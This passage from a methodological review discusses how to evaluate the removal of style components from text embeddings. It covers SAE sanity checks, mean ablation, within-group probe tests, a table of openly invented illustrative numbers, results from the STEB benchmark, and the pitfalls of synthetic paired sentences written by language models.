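Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the latents need to be learned. They trained SAEs on a language model while keeping some parts random, then scored them on *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for targeted edits. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edits change the target fact and how well they preserve the others. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. SAEs whose latents had to stay close to random starting directions did about as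 well, and reached 0.78 in one setting.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This is a useful warning, but the near-random latents were not very random, because they only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. That leaves up to 36% of their squared length free for learning. SAEs with fully random decoder directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62, and an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve every other fact perfectly. The ordinary SAEs were therefore clearly better than the fully random ones.

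Mean ablation checks for a different artefact. Suppose two texts have embeddings (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and the second coordinate is 3 for every text. The cosine distance between the two embeddings is 0.2. Zeroing the second coordinate increases the distance to 2, the maximum, even though that coordinate doesn't distinguish any texts. Mean ablation replaces the coordinate with its mean, 3, so the distance stays at 0.2. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean ablation preserves what is constant across the data.

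*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments on language models with mean ablation to check that the findings did not depend on zeroing. The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less in a finished embedding. A linear probe trained anew after ablation does equally well under both methods, because its offset corrects for the constant difference between them. If cosine-based results differ between the methods, the component's average causes the difference, and the zero-ablation result is weak evidence about style.

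### Testing again within groups

A probe for politeness may do better than chance after the removal because it can still detect formality. He and colleagues give a formula for how much this can explain. If *β* is the share of polite texts that are formal minus the share of impolite texts that are formal, then knowing only whether a text is formal gives an AUROC for politeness of at most

½ + |β|/2.

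With shares of 80% and 20%, this is 0.8. A probe that scores higher must be detecting politeness in some other way.

However, a lower score does not prove that a removal is clean. In the chest X-rays, chest tubes were still detectable after LEACE among images with the same diagnosis. The embeddings had seemed to contain no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, because the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.804 for whether the patient had a tube, while the diagnosis alone gave 0.886.

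The within-group test can also show that a removal has made a feature easier to detect. He et al. tried a method that calculates the average difference between the embeddings of X-rays with and without a tube, then subtracts it from the embedding of each X-ray with a tube. Much of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis, the method subtracts too much and creates a new difference between X-rays with and without a tube. Within these groups, the tube was easier for a neural network to detect after the subtraction than in the original embeddings, by 0.066 to 0.142.

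Running the test on politeness and formality requires polite and impolite sentences at both levels of formality. Patel and colleagues' pairs are labelled for only one style each, so they aren't enough. A suitable set would contain four versions of each message, one for each combination. The rarest combination limits the test, so He and colleagues used only pairs of facial attributes with at least 100 photographs of every combination in each test set.

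### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the percent accuracy of the best new probe for one style after one component is removed. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Component removed | Sarcasm | Formality | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 86 | 98 |
| Sarcasm | **52** | 85 | 99 |
| Formality | 77 | **75** | 97 |
| Capitals | 90 | 74 | **51** |

The diagonal cells, in bold, show how accurately a probe detects the target property after removal, and should be close to 50, which is chance. Removing the sarcasm and capitals components meets this standard, but removing the formality component does not. Probe accuracy for formality fell by 11 points but is still well above chance, so the encoder must also represent formality elsewhere.

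The off-diagonal cells show side effects, and should be close to the first row if the removal is clean. Suppose removing random components of equal size usually changes the accuracies by up to 2 points. Then removing the sarcasm or formality component has no detectable side effects. Removing the capitals component has two, lowering the accuracy for formality by 12 points and raising the accuracy for sarcasm by 12. The rise may have occurred because capitals had interfered with the sarcasm probe, which was trained on few examples.

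The average signed change in the other styles is zero for both the sarcasm component and the capitals component, although only the first is clean. This is the same problem as with iBERT's average non-target reduction. It also affects targeted probe perturbation, which *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) defines as

drop in the target's accuracy − average drop in the other accuracies.

By this formula, the sarcasm component scores 26 − 0 = 26, the formality component 11 − 1 = 10 and the capitals component 47 − 0 = 47. The capitals component gets the best score even though removing it has by far the worst side effects.

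Averaging absolute changes would stop rises and falls from cancelling, but could still hide a serious problem. With 39 non-target styles, a 30-point fall in one adds less than a point to the average. It is better to publish every cell and point out the worst. A table for 40 styles has 1,560 off-diagonal cells, and about 78 of them would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, so the worst cell should be compared with the worst cell from each random removal.

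For SAEs, the table may also depend on how many latents the researcher removes. *ClasSAE* (2026) found that one type of SAE can do better than others at targeted probe perturbation when few latents are removed but worse when many are. Separate tables for, say, 1, 10 and 50 latents would show whether a clean result depends on the number removed.

### What existing benchmarks can supply

*SAEBench* (2025) uses targeted probe perturbation to test SAEs, but the SAEs are from language models, and each text in the test has exactly one class. A sentence can be both formal and sarcastic, so a version for styles would need a separate yes-or-no probe for each style.

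The broadest benchmark for style encoders is STEB, which Rivera Soto and colleagues released in June 2026. It has 96 datasets in seven languages, and they used it to compare 40 models on five tasks:

- **Pair classification:** decide whether two texts share a label, such as the same author.
- **Clustering:** group texts by author, register or another label.
- **Retrieval:** find other texts by the same author.
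- **Order alignment:** put texts in the same stylistic order as a reference set, as in STEL. The reported scores come from a harder version with a distractor on the same topic.
- **Probing:** predict linguistic features with a linear probe. Each feature has five equally common levels, so guessing gives 20%.

Some of the English results, on a scale from 0 to 100, are:

| Encoder | Clustering | Order alignment | Retrieval | Probing | Overall |
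|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-MUD (a version of LUAR) | 20.0 | 20.8 | 75.7 | 53.0 | 50.7 |
| StyleDistance | 18.5 | 44.0 | 49.6 | 57.9 | 49.3 |
| STAR | 25.9 | 23.9 | 67.0 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, no style training | 13.2 | 20.7 | 61.1 | 57.9 | 47.1 |

StyleDistance has the highest score in this table on order alignment and LUAR-MUD has the highest on retrieval, but their overall scores are almost equal. When Rivera Soto and colleagues weighted the results by a stricter definition of style that emphasizes independence from content, StyleDistance scored 56.1 and STAR scored 44.9. StyleDistance's training data included two of the eleven datasets for content independence, which may explain part of its lead.

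These scores describe intact encoders and can't predict how cleanly a style can be removed. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding records formality and the second records politeness. Rotating all embeddings by 45 degrees mixes the two styles in both coordinates. Distances and angles don't change, so the STEB scores would stay the same, apart from randomness in training and clustering. But zeroing the first coordinate, which removed only formality before the rotation, now removes part of both styles. The scores also don't depend on how iBERT divides an embedding among its senses, because STEB uses only their sum.

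STEB would be more informative if researchers ran it before and after a removal. Its order alignment datasets contain parallel texts, and its probing task already trains new linear probes. Researchers would have to report each feature separately, since an average over many features would barely change if one were lost. They would also need to add nonlinear probes and tests within groups.

### The limits of synthetic pairs

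A component that looks clean on single sentences may behave differently on a blog post. Patel and colleagues' sentences have between 10 and 30 words, which is enough to show capitals or a contraction, but not habits that only appear over several paragraphs, such as varying sentence length. In STEB's tests of other languages, the ranking of the encoders depended on how Rivera Soto and colleagues handled long texts. The MSR encoder came first when they cut the texts off, but StyleDistance and Wegmann and colleagues' 2022 encoder did best when they averaged the embeddings of successive chunks.

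The labels are imperfect too. The annotators who checked them agreed with each other only moderately (0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though some disagreement is probably unavoidable for styles like humour. If the 8% of labels they rejected are wrong, even a perfect probe would score about 92%.

A more serious problem is that language models may change more of a text than they should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only one property of a text, such as its sentiment, but it nearly always corrected typos as well. If a researcher paired human originals with such rewrites, a component for sentiment could respond to misspellings too.

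They address this by having the model rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and comparing the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling. Patel and colleagues' pairs already have a similar advantage, because GPT-4 wrote both sentences. But comparing two rewrites cancels only the changes that the model makes in both directions. If GPT-4 lengthens sentences when it makes them formal and shortens them when it makes them informal, length will still differ within the pairs.

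Researchers can check whether paired sincere and sarcastic sentences differ in more than sarcasm by training a classifier only on the number of words, contractions and punctuation marks in each sentence. If the classifier can distinguish sincere sentences from sarcastic ones, the pairs also differ in at least one of these counts.

The result can also depend on which language model writes the sentences. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), three models retold 96 short texts about a bus journey in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. A classifier trained on the three authors' own writing recognised 96.6% of passages by them that it had not seen, but 66.4% of the imitations. It recognised 84% of Mistral's versions of Proust and 49% of GPT-4o's. Some of the drop may come from the subject, since the originals are not about a bus journey. The subject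 can't explain the difference between the models, because they all retold the same texts.

A component fitted to sarcastic text generated by one language model may fail on sarcastic text generated by another. The safest test uses pairs from a second language model, along with human-written pairs where they exist. The original STEL has human-written pairs for its formality tasks.
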